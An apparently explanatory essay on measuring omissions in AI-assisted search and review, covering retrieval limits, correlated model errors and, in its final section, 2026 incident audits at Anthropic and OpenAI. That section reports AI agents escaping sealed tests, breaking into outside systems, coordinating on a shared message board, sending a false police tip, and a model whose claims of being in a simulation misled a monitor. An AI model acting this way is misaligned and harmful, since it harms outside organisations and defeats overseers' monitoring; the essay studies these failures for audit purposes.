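Both methods miss most omissions even when these cases are excluded. They are arguably not omissions, because a doctor who reads the whole note will still come across the finding, although in 55 of the 61 such notes in the full collection it is under the wrong heading. Among the other 236 notes, the single prompt catches 44 percent and the four-step method about 31 percent. The single prompt missed 70 of the 150 notes where no trace of the fact remained.

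The thresholds also did not work as well on real notes. On 261 notes from the commercial scribes, the single prompt flagged 85 percent of those with a verified omission, but also 44 percent of those in which reviewers had verified no error. After the team reset the threshold, those rates fell to 32 percent and 5 percent. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier review had missed or judged too minor to count.

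### Two newer detectors

Lin, Welch and colleagues (*OmitEHR*, 2026) try to learn what belongs in a hospital summary from doctors' past summaries. They train a small model to predict which sentences in a patient's record a doctor would have covered. An AI judge then checks whether a new AI-written summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences. Two doctors reviewed 250 of the omissions the judge flagged in 25 summaries. At least one doctor confirmed 56 percent, and both confirmed 28 percent. When a general-purpose AI model chose the sentences instead, the figures were 33 and 7 percent.

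These figures measure the detector's precision but not its recall. Measuring recall would have required doctors to read about 580 sentences per patient. The detector is also likely to miss whatever doctors usually leave out of their summaries.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary includes a fact that somebody has already named. For example, a meeting transcript might record that nearly three quarters of primary schools did well. The method changes the figure in the transcript to "nearly two thirds" and uses a language model to measure how much less likely the unchanged summary becomes. The likelihood should drop noticeably if the summary includes the figure and change little if it doesn't.

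Using several replacements for each fact, the method was tested on 80 pairs of summaries and gave the summary that lacked a fact a higher omission score than the one that included it about 76 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model. A simpler version with one replacement did so 71 to 78 percent of the time, which fell to 59 to 62 percent after the researchers subtracted the effect of rewording the source. The method might help to confirm an omission, but only one that someone already suspects.

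### Let the model write the rule and let ordinary code make the list

Chen and colleagues found a way around the problem for some tasks. They reused the 15-word questions but asked three of the Qwen models to write the rule as a short Python function, which ordinary code then applied to every word. F1 scores were between 0.98 and 1.00. The smallest model, which had scored 0.26 when it listed the words, scored 0.999 when it wrote the function. The question already stated the rule, so the model only had to translate it into code. The researchers didn't test whether a model could infer a rule from examples.

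The regulator could use this for some requests. Suppose it wants every complaint that arrived in May about a car built in 2019, and the mailroom records both dates in separate fields. A model can write the query, and ordinary code can run it over all 100,000 records. An official can read the query and spot mistakes, such as a condition of "after 1 May" that leaves out the first day of the month. Anyone can rerun the query on the frozen file and get the same list, and the program can report how many records it examined.

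A list that a model writes from memory, or from whatever its search tool returned, has no written rule for what to include. A second attempt may give a different list, and nothing shows which letters the model never considered.

For brake failure, however, whether a letter belongs depends on what it means. Suppose a first rule picks letters that contain both "brake" and "fail", and a second rule also accepts letters that contain both "pedal" and "floor". (The letters are invented.)

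| Letter | Reports brake failure? | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The brakes failed on the motorway." | Yes | Listed | Listed |
| "The pedal went to the floor and the car kept going." | Yes | Missed | Listed |
| "I pressed and pressed and we still rolled into the garage door." | Yes | Missed | Missed |
| "Your dealer failed to replace my brake light." | No | Wrongly listed | Wrongly listed |
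| "The pedal rubber came off and is lying on the floor." | No | Left out | Wrongly listed |

The second rule catches one more real failure and raises one more false alarm. The official could add "pressed" and "rolled", but drivers will always find other ways to describe a car that doesn't stop. The rule has the advantage that the official can read exactly what it tests, but reading it doesn't reveal which letters it misses.

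The official can at least try the rule on letters that are known to belong, such as those found in a random sample. Chen and colleagues did a similar check on program tests written by models, throwing out every set of tests that rejected a program they knew to be correct. This eliminated most of the sets, but it reduced the share of correct programs wrongly rejected from between 58 and 92 percent, depending on the model, to 5 percent or less. For one model's tests, the rate rose to about 6 percent on programs from other model families, so passing a check on familiar examples doesn't guarantee equal accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

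For categories that depend on meaning, one compromise is to list the letters with ordinary code and use a model only to judge them. The code can go through the mailroom's file one complaint number at a time, give each letter to the model and record a yes or a no. Fox and colleagues' cheapest judge cost 0.4 cents a note, and at that price 100,000 letters would cost about $400.

The model will still misjudge some letters, and if it also made the original list, its new readings won't be independent of the old ones. But every complaint number now has a verdict beside it, so a letter the model wrongly leaves out is recorded as a "no". The official can draw a random sample of the noes and have people read those letters.

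## What is lost when the same or similar models index, retrieve and check the source?

Most AI search tools prepare an archive in advance so that a search takes seconds, then show the model only the few items that look relevant. This is less thorough than having a model judge all 100,000 letters one by one. The tools can miss a complaint at any step, and a checker who uses the same tools will usually miss it at the same step.

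### One letter on its way to the list

Suppose a driver writes a three-page letter by hand, mostly about a dealer who kept her waiting. She mentions in the last paragraph that the brake pedal went to the floor on the way home. The mailroom scans the letter and sends it to the AI platform.

The platform first converts the scan to text. If the software can't read her handwriting, it may save an empty file and continue. Missing text is common even in tidy collections. *SESR-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for AI models that screen research papers, left out 5,418 papers, or 13.6 percent, because they had no title or abstract. That was sensible for a benchmark, but in a real search those papers would have been dropped before anyone judged them. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student feedback, 602 of 1,484 records had no abstract,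 and such records went to a person instead.

Conversion can also replace the original with a model's description of it. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) had a model describe tables and figures in words, and the search tools worked from those descriptions. If the driver had drawn the pedal flat against the floor and the model called it "a sketch of a car interior", every later step would depend on a description that leaves out the pedal.

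Next, the platform builds an index. Many systems turn each document or passage into an *embedding*, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that works like a set of coordinates, so passages with similar meanings should end up close together. But the list is the same length no matter how much the passage contains, so a page about a rude dealer with one line about a pedal will probably end up near other complaints about rude dealers.

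*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes documents that no query can bring to the top. Suppose each embedding is a single number. Three letters have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the search tool multiplies each by the query's number and ranks them by the result. Any positive query puts letter 3 first and any negative query puts letter 1 first, so letter 2 never comes first. Most current tools avoid this by scaling all embeddings to the same length, so that a query with a letter's own coordinates will find it, but the official still has to think of words that produce an embedding near those coordinates.

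To answer a request, the tool turns the request into an embedding too and retrieves the passages with the closest coordinates, often up to a fixed number. A letter just past that cut-off is excluded. A slower and more capable model then ranks the retrieved passages, an arrangement that *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) calls retrieve-then-rerank. The ranking model might well detect the pedal mentioned in a letter's last paragraph, but it can only reorder the letters it receives, and it passes on only the top of its list.

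Finally, a model reads each remaining letter and decides whether it belongs. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that AI screeners excluded several papers about participation because the abstracts never used the words "participation" or "contribution", whereas people kept them because of the context. In one test of matching pictures with captions in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), an AI assessor accepted only 65 percent of the matches that an expert accepted. By contrast, a model specially trained for one screening task in *CARF* (2026) missed only 7 of 166 relevant articles, though it also kept 178 that the reference labels excluded.

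The table uses invented figures to follow 5,600 brake-failure complaints through these stages. The last column gives the recall a checker would measure by sampling the complaints that reached a stage and looking for them on the final list.

| Stage | Complaints that reach it | Complaints it loses | Recall measured from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| File conversion | 5,600 | 280 | 64% |
| Indexing | 5,320 | 120 | 68% |
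| Retrieval | 5,200 | 900 | 69% |
| Ranking | 4,300 | 300 | 84% |
| Judging | 4,000 | 400 | 90% |

An official who rereads what the judging model rejected will find some of the 400 omissions it caused, but none of the other 1,600. Using the platform's own search, the official might find a few of those 1,600, but not the 400 of them that never reached the index in a usable form.

To find out which stage failed, the official can take a missed letter from a random sample of the mailroom's file. A technician can then check whether the platform has any text for the letter, whether the index contains it, how low it ranked in the search results and what the judging model returned for it.

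### What an embedding can't represent

Better training fixes many search errors, but Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that embeddings of a fixed size can't handle every possible request. Suppose an archive has *n* documents, each embedding has *d* numbers, and every request has *k* right answers. For the search tool to handle any request, each possible set of *k* documents needs a query that scores its members at least 2γ above every other document. The proof then counts how many such queries can fit in the embedding space.

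1. Two different sets need two different queries, and because of the gap those queries must lie at least 2γ apart.
2. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap.
3. Every query has length 1, so all the balls fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ.
4. The large ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of the small ones.

The number of possible sets, C(*n*, *k*), can't exceed that limit, which gives

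d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

Weller and colleagues consider a γ of 0.1 roughly standard. At that value, an archive of 100,000 documents needs at least 329 numbers per embedding for sets of 100 documents and 2,334 for sets of 1,000. The formula gives about 9,000 for sets of 5,600, the size of the brake-failure population. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 numbers, and those in web search usually have fewer than 1,000.

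Embeddings may still be able to find the brake failures. The theorem shows that at least one set of 5,600 complaints can't be retrieved, but nearly all such sets are jumbles that nobody would ask for. Weller and colleagues say they can't predict which kinds of request will fail, and they have no result for a user who can accept a few mistakes.

A test called LIMIT checks whether real embedding models struggle to find the right documents. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that one person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with exactly two right answers. The answers all come from the same 46 people, in nearly every possible pairing. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20 percent of the right answers into their first 100 results. When only those 46 people's documents were left, the best model still put fewer than 60 percent of the right answers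 in the first two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received all 46 documents at once, answered all 1,000 questions correctly, so the questions were easy for a model that could read the documents.

An ordinary keyword search scored almost perfectly on LIMIT because the questions and documents used the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in the documents of LIMIT's small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the keyword search's score fell by almost 90 percent, while the score of one of the better embedding models fell by 39 percent. Neither tool is reliable in the case of the driver with the pedal. But they fail for different reasons, so running both will probably find letters that either would miss alone.

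The size of the embedding probably doesn't explain the failures. When Weller and colleagues let a computer choose the coordinates freely, using the correct answers, 12 numbers per document were enough for the 46-document version of LIMIT. Real models use hundreds or thousands and still failed. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two independent studies which concluded that geometry isn't the main difficulty in LIMIT. It reports the same pattern on realistic benchmarks, where models often retrieve far less than their document embeddings would allow. If so, the document embeddings are usable, but the model hasn't learned where to place the query.

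Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, put more emphasis on how documents are represented. They constructed requests for which a single embedding per document would have to be exponentially large, but several smaller embeddings per document would be enough. On a benchmark based on these requests, single-embedding models did poorly and further training barely helped, while models with several embeddings per document did better and improved a lot with training. A regulator whose index misses letters might therefore gain more from a different kind of index than from a bigger one of the same kind. If nothing changes, a second search of the same index will tend to miss the same letters.

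### Papers that every screen rejected

Researchers who review a scientific literature also narrow a large set of papers in stages. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) documents this process in unusual detail and compares people and AI models as screeners for a review of how people interpret each other's gaze.

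| Step | Papers |
|---|---|
| Distinct papers from the database searches | 5,291 |
| Left after the review's lead read the titles | 1,131 |
| Kept by at least one of four screens | 922 |
| Available in full, and read by the lead | 859 |
| Eligible for the review | 316 |

The lead, a team of four psychology students, and seven runs of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 or Gemini 3.1 each rated the titles and abstracts of the same 1,131 papers. Four of these nine screeners decided which papers went on to a full reading. A paper went on if the lead, the students, one GPT-5.4 run or one Gemini 3 run kept it.

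Five of the nine screens, including both human ones, had a recall of 82 to 84 percent. The other four ranged from 66 to 80 percent. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 83 percent with the papers in files of about 100 and 67 percent with all of them in one file, so how a team gives a model its documents can matter more than which model it chooses.

All these percentages are shares of the 316. Figalová and colleagues call this *partial verification*, because the truth was established only for papers that an earlier step had let through. All four deciding screens rejected 209 papers, so nobody read them and they couldn't count as misses. Another 63 were unavailable, and the lead had already discarded 4,160 by title, in a step that the study didn't evaluate.

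The effect on recall could be large or negligible. The lead found 262 of the 316, or 83 percent. If 1 percent of the 4,160 discarded titles were eligible, the population would grow by about 42 papers and the lead's recall would fall to 73 percent. The title screen was deliberately cautious, so the real number may be much smaller, but the study provides no way to estimate it. Some of the 209 may have been relevant. A later GPT-5.4 run, which did not affect which papers went forward, kept 13 of them. On a second look, 11 were clearly off topic and two would have deserved a full reading, but nobody has established whether those two belong in the population.

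Seven eligible papers were each found by only one of the nine screens, and in every case it was a human one. The lead found six and the students found one. This count somewhat favors the human screens, because seven of the nine screens were AI runs and four of those used GPT-5.4. A paper that GPT-5.4 was good at spotting would usually turn up in more than one run and so not count as a unique find. AI runs also found six eligible papers that the lead and the students had both missed. The lead had the further advantage of having seen all 5,291 titles, and made the final decisions on eligibility.

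Figalová and colleagues suggest that future studies check all the papers that didn't advance, or an independent sample of them, much as the official sampled what the keyword filter had discarded.

### When the judge also does the ranking

Engineers who compare search tools need to know which documents are relevant, and they increasingly ask an AI model to judge this. This works reasonably well unless the search tool uses the same model. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel et al., 2025) calls this problem *circularity* and compares it to declaring a search engine's top ten results relevant and then giving the engine a perfect score.

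Dietz and colleagues tested the effect of having the same model rank and judge results, using 60 entries to a 2024 contest in TREC, the series of search trials that NIST organises. Human judges and an AI judge called Umbrela both scored the entries, and disagreed about which entry was better in about 8 percent of pairs. When the researchers had Umbrela reorder each entry's results and scored them all again, the disagreement rose to 18 percent of pairs. Among the top 20 entries, the published correlation implies disagreement on about 28 percent. Umbrela gave twelve of the reordered entries more than 0.95 out of 1, but human judges gave the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72.

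The reordering did improve the results, according to the human judges. A search company would be right to use Umbrela for ranking, as long as it measured the outcome another way. The experiment is also an extreme case, because the ranking and the scoring used the same grades.

Weaker links between ranker and judge also bias the results. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used eight ranking models as judges, and each tended to favour itself and then its own family. In one family, the smaller and larger models each put themselves first and the other second. Balog and colleagues found that AI judges favour AI rankers in general. They also describe an entry, built to exploit a known AI judge, that came fifth in the automatic scoring and 28th in the human scoring.

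Having a person check the results at the end doesn't necessarily help. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to agree with it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. They suggest adding some deliberately wrong labels to see whether the checkers object.

Search trials have an older bias that resembles partial verification. Nobody can judge millions of documents, so the organisers pool the top results from all the entries, have people judge that pool, and treat everything outside it as irrelevant. This penalises a new tool for finding relevant documents that the earlier entries missed. Meng and colleagues noticed this with the ranking model Rank1. On one data set, people had judged only 71 percent of the documents that one version ranked in its top ten, compared with 97 percent for an older family of rankers. Rank1 scored lower, probably in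 part because nobody had judged many of the relevant documents it found.

Nelson and colleagues measured this bias by removing the documents that only one family of search tools had contributed and treating them as irrelevant. Across four data sets, this put 19 pairs of tools in the wrong order. Their remedy, having an AI model judge every new document that a new tool retrieves, corrected all 19. Their claim that this leaves no relevant document unassessed is true only of documents that at least one tool retrieved. A document that all eleven of their tools miss stays outside the pool and doesn't affect any tool's score.

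### Does a different model restore independence?

One precaution is to have another company's model do the checking. How much that helps depends on how often the two models miss the same things.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of the 5,600 complaints. If their misses are independent, the second misses 10 percent of what the first missed, so together they miss 1 percent, or 56 complaints. But if the second misses 60 percent of what the first missed, together they miss 6 percent, or 336. Each checker finds 90 percent of the complaints in both cases. In the second case, an estimate based on the overlap between their lists would put the combined list at 99.8 percent complete, when it is actually 94 percent complete.

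Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how often models make the same mistake. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, with answers from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models, even when they had different makers. (This 60 percent is not the one in the worked example. It concerns *which* wrong answer two models give once both are wrong, whereas the example needs to know how often the second model fails when the first has failed.)

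Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take two models that each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 81 percent of questions and would coincide on a wrong answer in about 0.3 percent, so chance agreement is 81.3 percent. If they actually agree on 88 percent, their similarity is 6.7 / 18.7, or about 0.36. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means identical answers. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

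Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and difficult questions explained little of the trend. In a separate test, AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, for example, rated a small model from its own family 71 percent correct and a larger one from another company 67 percent, although the larger one was more accurate. Goel and colleagues worry that people will rely more on AI checkers just as those checkers become more likely to miss the same errors.

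Both studies rely heavily on multiple-choice tests, which might exaggerate shared errors because models tend to pick the same plausible wrong option. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the errors were again correlated. They then simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers' choices had been unrelated. But some of those applicants must have been people any sensible employer would turn down, so the 20 percent figure overstates the effect of shared errors.

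Studies from 2026 point the same way:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers. It quotes 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though from other research. Surprising events will also push any group of forecasters wrong in the same direction.
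- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) concerns rough numerical estimates with no options to choose from. Errors of different models correlated at 0.59. At that level, 30 estimates are worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.59), or about 1.65 independent ones. Models of the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

Unlike the evidence above, the screening study by Figalová and colleagues measures omissions directly, though on a small scale. The first GPT-5.4 run missed 55 of the 316 eligible papers, and the published counts for pairs of screens show how many of those 55 a second screen would also have missed.

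| Second screen | Share of the 316 it missed | Of GPT-5.4's 55 misses, it also missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 again | 17% | 40 (73%) |
| Gemini 3 | 23% | 21 (38%) |
| Student team | 18% | 20 (36%) |
| Review lead | 17% | 9 (16%) |

If the screens were independent, the two percentages in each row would be about equal. Only the lead's screen looks independent of GPT-5.4's. Running the same model again is a poor check. Another company's model was much better, and about as good as the students, although Gemini 3 did so partly by keeping 63 percent of all the papers.

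However, partial verification makes the results in the last three rows look better than they are. A paper that GPT-5.4 missed could be among the 316 only if Gemini 3, the students or the lead kept it, so the table omits any paper that all of them rejected. The finding that the lead and the students together missed only six papers has the same limitation, because it counts only papers that an AI run kept.

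Human readers share errors too, as the students' row suggests, and a second AI check can be worth having even when it isn't independent. In the worked example, the second checker finds 224 of the 560 complaints that the first one missed. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same 300 claims and evidence, then added a second stage in which other model calls proposed quotations for and against each claim and an auditor model assessed them. This raised every first-stage model's score by 3 to 10 percentage points, but it also overturned 4 or 5 in every hundred correct verdicts. An auditor from another model family was neither more accurate nor more independent. For the best single model, taking the majority of five answers worked as well as the second stage.

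A majority vote is a poor way to look for omissions. In the Colombian test, 15 models voting together got 84 percent of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, yet at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Some of that will be luck, with 15 models and only a handful of options. The official doesn't need the models to agree, because a person can read any letter that one of them flags. This produces more false alarms, but each takes only a few minutes to check.

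Many workflows send people only the cases where two models disagree. The review of student-feedback research used this rule with models from two companies, each run without access to the other's answers, and people also checked borderline records. The review warns that models may fail in correlated ways. Under this rule, a record that both models confidently reject never reaches a person, so the official should have people check a random sample of those records too.

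All these comparisons gave every model the same items to read. In a search system, two checkers might miss very different letters or exactly the same ones, depending on whether they share an index. Separate indexes seem to differ a good deal. When Nelson and colleagues pooled the top 100 results from eleven search tools, each document appeared on average in only about three of the lists. Most of those documents were probably irrelevant, though, and the tools may agree more on the relevant ones.

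When both models use the same index, the choice of second model hardly matters. In the table of stages, 4,000 of the 5,600 complaints reached the judging model, which missed 400 of them. If a second model rereads the same 4,000 and finds 40 percent of the missed complaints, recall rises from 64 to 67 percent. A perfect second model would raise it to 71 percent. To do better, the regulator has to give the second model the mailroom's scans and let it convert and search them with different software.

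## What happened when AI developers searched their own transcripts for incidents?

In the summer of 2026, AI companies had to search their own records in this way. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, then searched its own tests for similar incidents.

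Developers usually keep a *transcript* of each run, recording what the model wrote, the commands it issued and the replies it got. A single run can last more than a day, so nobody can read them all. The transcripts are the source, and the population is every incident they contain. The system under audit is the search for incidents, including any AI model that reads the transcripts. In Anthropic's largest search, that model was Claude itself.

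### The July scan and the transcripts it missed

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. All three happened in exercises where Claude had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured test environment gave it access. Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

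The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". That count depends on which tests Anthropic believed could reach the internet. Neither Anthropic nor its partner had known about the faulty configuration until that week, so their beliefs about internet access were a poor basis for deciding which runs to review.

The list was incomplete. In a second report, on 9 September, Anthropic said it had relied on an *agentic search*, in which AI agents decide for themselves where to look, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was preparing to investigate the incidents. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving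 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The fourth incident wasn't in any of the 141,006 transcripts, so rereading them more carefully could not have revealed it. Anthropic found it because somebody had to gather the transcripts again for another purpose, much as an auditor finds an unrecorded debt by checking payments made after the year end. If the company hadn't brought in METR, the missing set of transcripts might have gone unnoticed for longer.

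Members of the US Congress had meanwhile relied on the incomplete list. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar, they wrote that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. The fourth incident dated from January and had gone undetected for about seven months.

Routine checks had not caught any of these incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally used software to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, so a random 1 percent sample would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of those six.

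A log of network traffic would have been a better starting point. Network equipment can record every connection that leaves a test machine, regardless of what the model writes or what its developers believe about the configuration. With a complete log, developers could identify which runs reached the internet before reading any transcripts. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed their transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

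### 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training exercises, and the logs of helper agents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

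This search was much better than the first because it was no longer limited to transcripts from tests that somebody suspected of being open to the internet. The company still chose which categories to include, and it covered "many", but not all, of the non-cybersecurity evaluations.

One known incident seems to be outside the 481 million. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. Anthropic did not cover that incident in its September report and promised a separate assessment. The institute ran the test, so its transcripts were presumably not part of the scan, and transcripts held by other outside testers may be missing too.

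The first stage discarded about 472 million transcripts, or 98 percent of the total. Anthropic's description of the scan doesn't include a recall figure for this stage. The filter was probably good, since a model that breaks into an outside system will usually leave an address in the transcript. But it could miss a run if a tool hid the address or the transcript broke off early. A random sample of the discarded transcripts would hardly help, because the four incidents involved only seven runs, or about one in 69 million.

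The scan found the four known incidents again, which is weak evidence that it works. Even if the four were a random sample of all incidents, a search that catches only 47 percent of them would find all four about one time in twenty. They were also far from random. Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the scan, and all four happened in evaluations that came from the same partner and had the same kind of fault. A harder test would plant invented incidents involving other tools and other kinds of task, and check whether both stages catch them.

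The second stage relied on Claude to judge what other copies of Claude had done. Anthropic's own experiments give a reason for caution. Anthropic tested a separate monitor, also built on a Claude model, on the transcript of the most serious incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

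In another incident, the monitor would probably have noticed nothing if the model itself hadn't remarked on the harm. Anthropic is trying to make the monitor harder to mislead. The wide scan did find the Mythos 5 incident, so its reader may have had better instructions, but this stage would be most likely to miss an unknown incident with an equally persuasive excuse.

The scan makes it unlikely that the transcripts it covered contain many other obvious break-ins like the first four. It can't rule out a few unusual ones, and it can't be used to estimate the number of less serious incidents.

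### The Philadelphia police had the date

On 18 July, five days before Anthropic began its review, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a police page about an unsolved homicide. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* quotes the tip, in which Claude claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page didn't describe a suspect. According to Search Engine Journal, the department flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to its Real-Time Crime Center.

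The police say Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September. That was 72 days after Claude sent it and 19 days after Anthropic published the result of its wide scan. Anthropic told the police about the submission in October, in the same week that it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this and other cases. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

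The tip is consistent with the September report, because Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the four break-ins. It's unclear whether the transcript was among the 481 million. If it was, the police website's address should have sent it to the second stage, where Claude either overlooked it or judged it too minor to count. If it wasn't, the scan left out a test in which Claude was using real websites. Either way, the report's finding of "no other cases of similar or worse severity" didn't mean that nothing else had happened.

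The police record is independent in origin, custody and timing, but it didn't help anyone discover the incident. Claude had left the optional name and contact fields blank, and the department had no obvious reason to connect one spam message with an AI company. The software registry was in a similar position, because its security systems removed Mythos 5's package within an hour. These records could confirm an incident, but only after Anthropic knew about it and someone knew which record to ask for. Anthropic could make that easier by using its network logs to list the outside sites its tests had contacted, and asking those sites what they had received.

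Anthropic describes the October list as the cases "identified to date". It is still reviewing transcripts from training, internal use and tests with web access, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, and has promised to report what else it finds.

### Eleven months of flags that nobody recorded

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August describes a different gap. The company pays people, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 of these people worked between May 2025 and April 2026 without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated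 to any review mechanisms".

A search for flags from these platforms during those eleven months would have found none, just as it would have if no contractor had ever asked about weapons. A control total could have distinguished the two situations. If a filter logs a verdict on every exchange, including the harmless ones, a technician can compare the number of verdicts with the number of exchanges. Here, the technician would have found zero verdicts for 133 million exchanges. But someone has to think to make the comparison, and Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

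Since the flags didn't exist, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that a person had sent in the period, which is a sounder method than an agentic search because the model doesn't choose what to read. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
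| Deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, although a few could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This was all vouching, since staff started from what Sonnet 5 had flagged. The Next Web's account doesn't mention any sample of transcripts that Sonnet 5 had not flagged. Such a sample could reveal a common error, such as missing a dangerous question split over several messages.

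Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also says that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right, because the omission of an entire platform from the company's list of risks suggests that its method for making the list may have missed other things too.

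Anthropic also had Mythos 5 check a draft of the report for omissions and misrepresentations. The model objected that Anthropic had redacted an important incident in full when it could have included a less detailed version. Mythos 5 could identify this omission because it could search internal messages, documents and code as well as read the draft. But a 24-minute review by one of Anthropic's own models is weak evidence that nothing else was missing.

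### What METR received from OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) examines the attack on Hugging Face and tries to measure how much of the evidence the investigators had. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to share a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

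The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so they depended on what OpenAI selected. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a plain text search for the message board's name, some of which were also in the first set.

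OpenAI also provided the 1.2 million entries from the board itself that began with "zz", the prefix agents used for messages. These entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The same storage area held about 18.8 million other entries. METR and an OpenAI researcher examined these and concluded that they didn't look like deliberate messages. METR's description of them relied partly on a random sample that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, selected. A short script would have been a safer way to draw the sample.

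METR tested the transcripts for completeness by tracing from the board. It picked 100 of the board's messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity between 7 and 13 July. The transcripts themselves covered a bit over 90 percent of that activity, because many had gaps and some broke off early. Anthropic's description of its wide scan has no comparable figure.

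METR's figures apply only to the board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though METR believes this accounted for a small minority of the relevant messages. OpenAI had chosen most of the transcripts because they mentioned the board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from them. The earlier search for signs of intrusion would probably catch some of those agents, but tracing messages from the board can't show how many that search missed.

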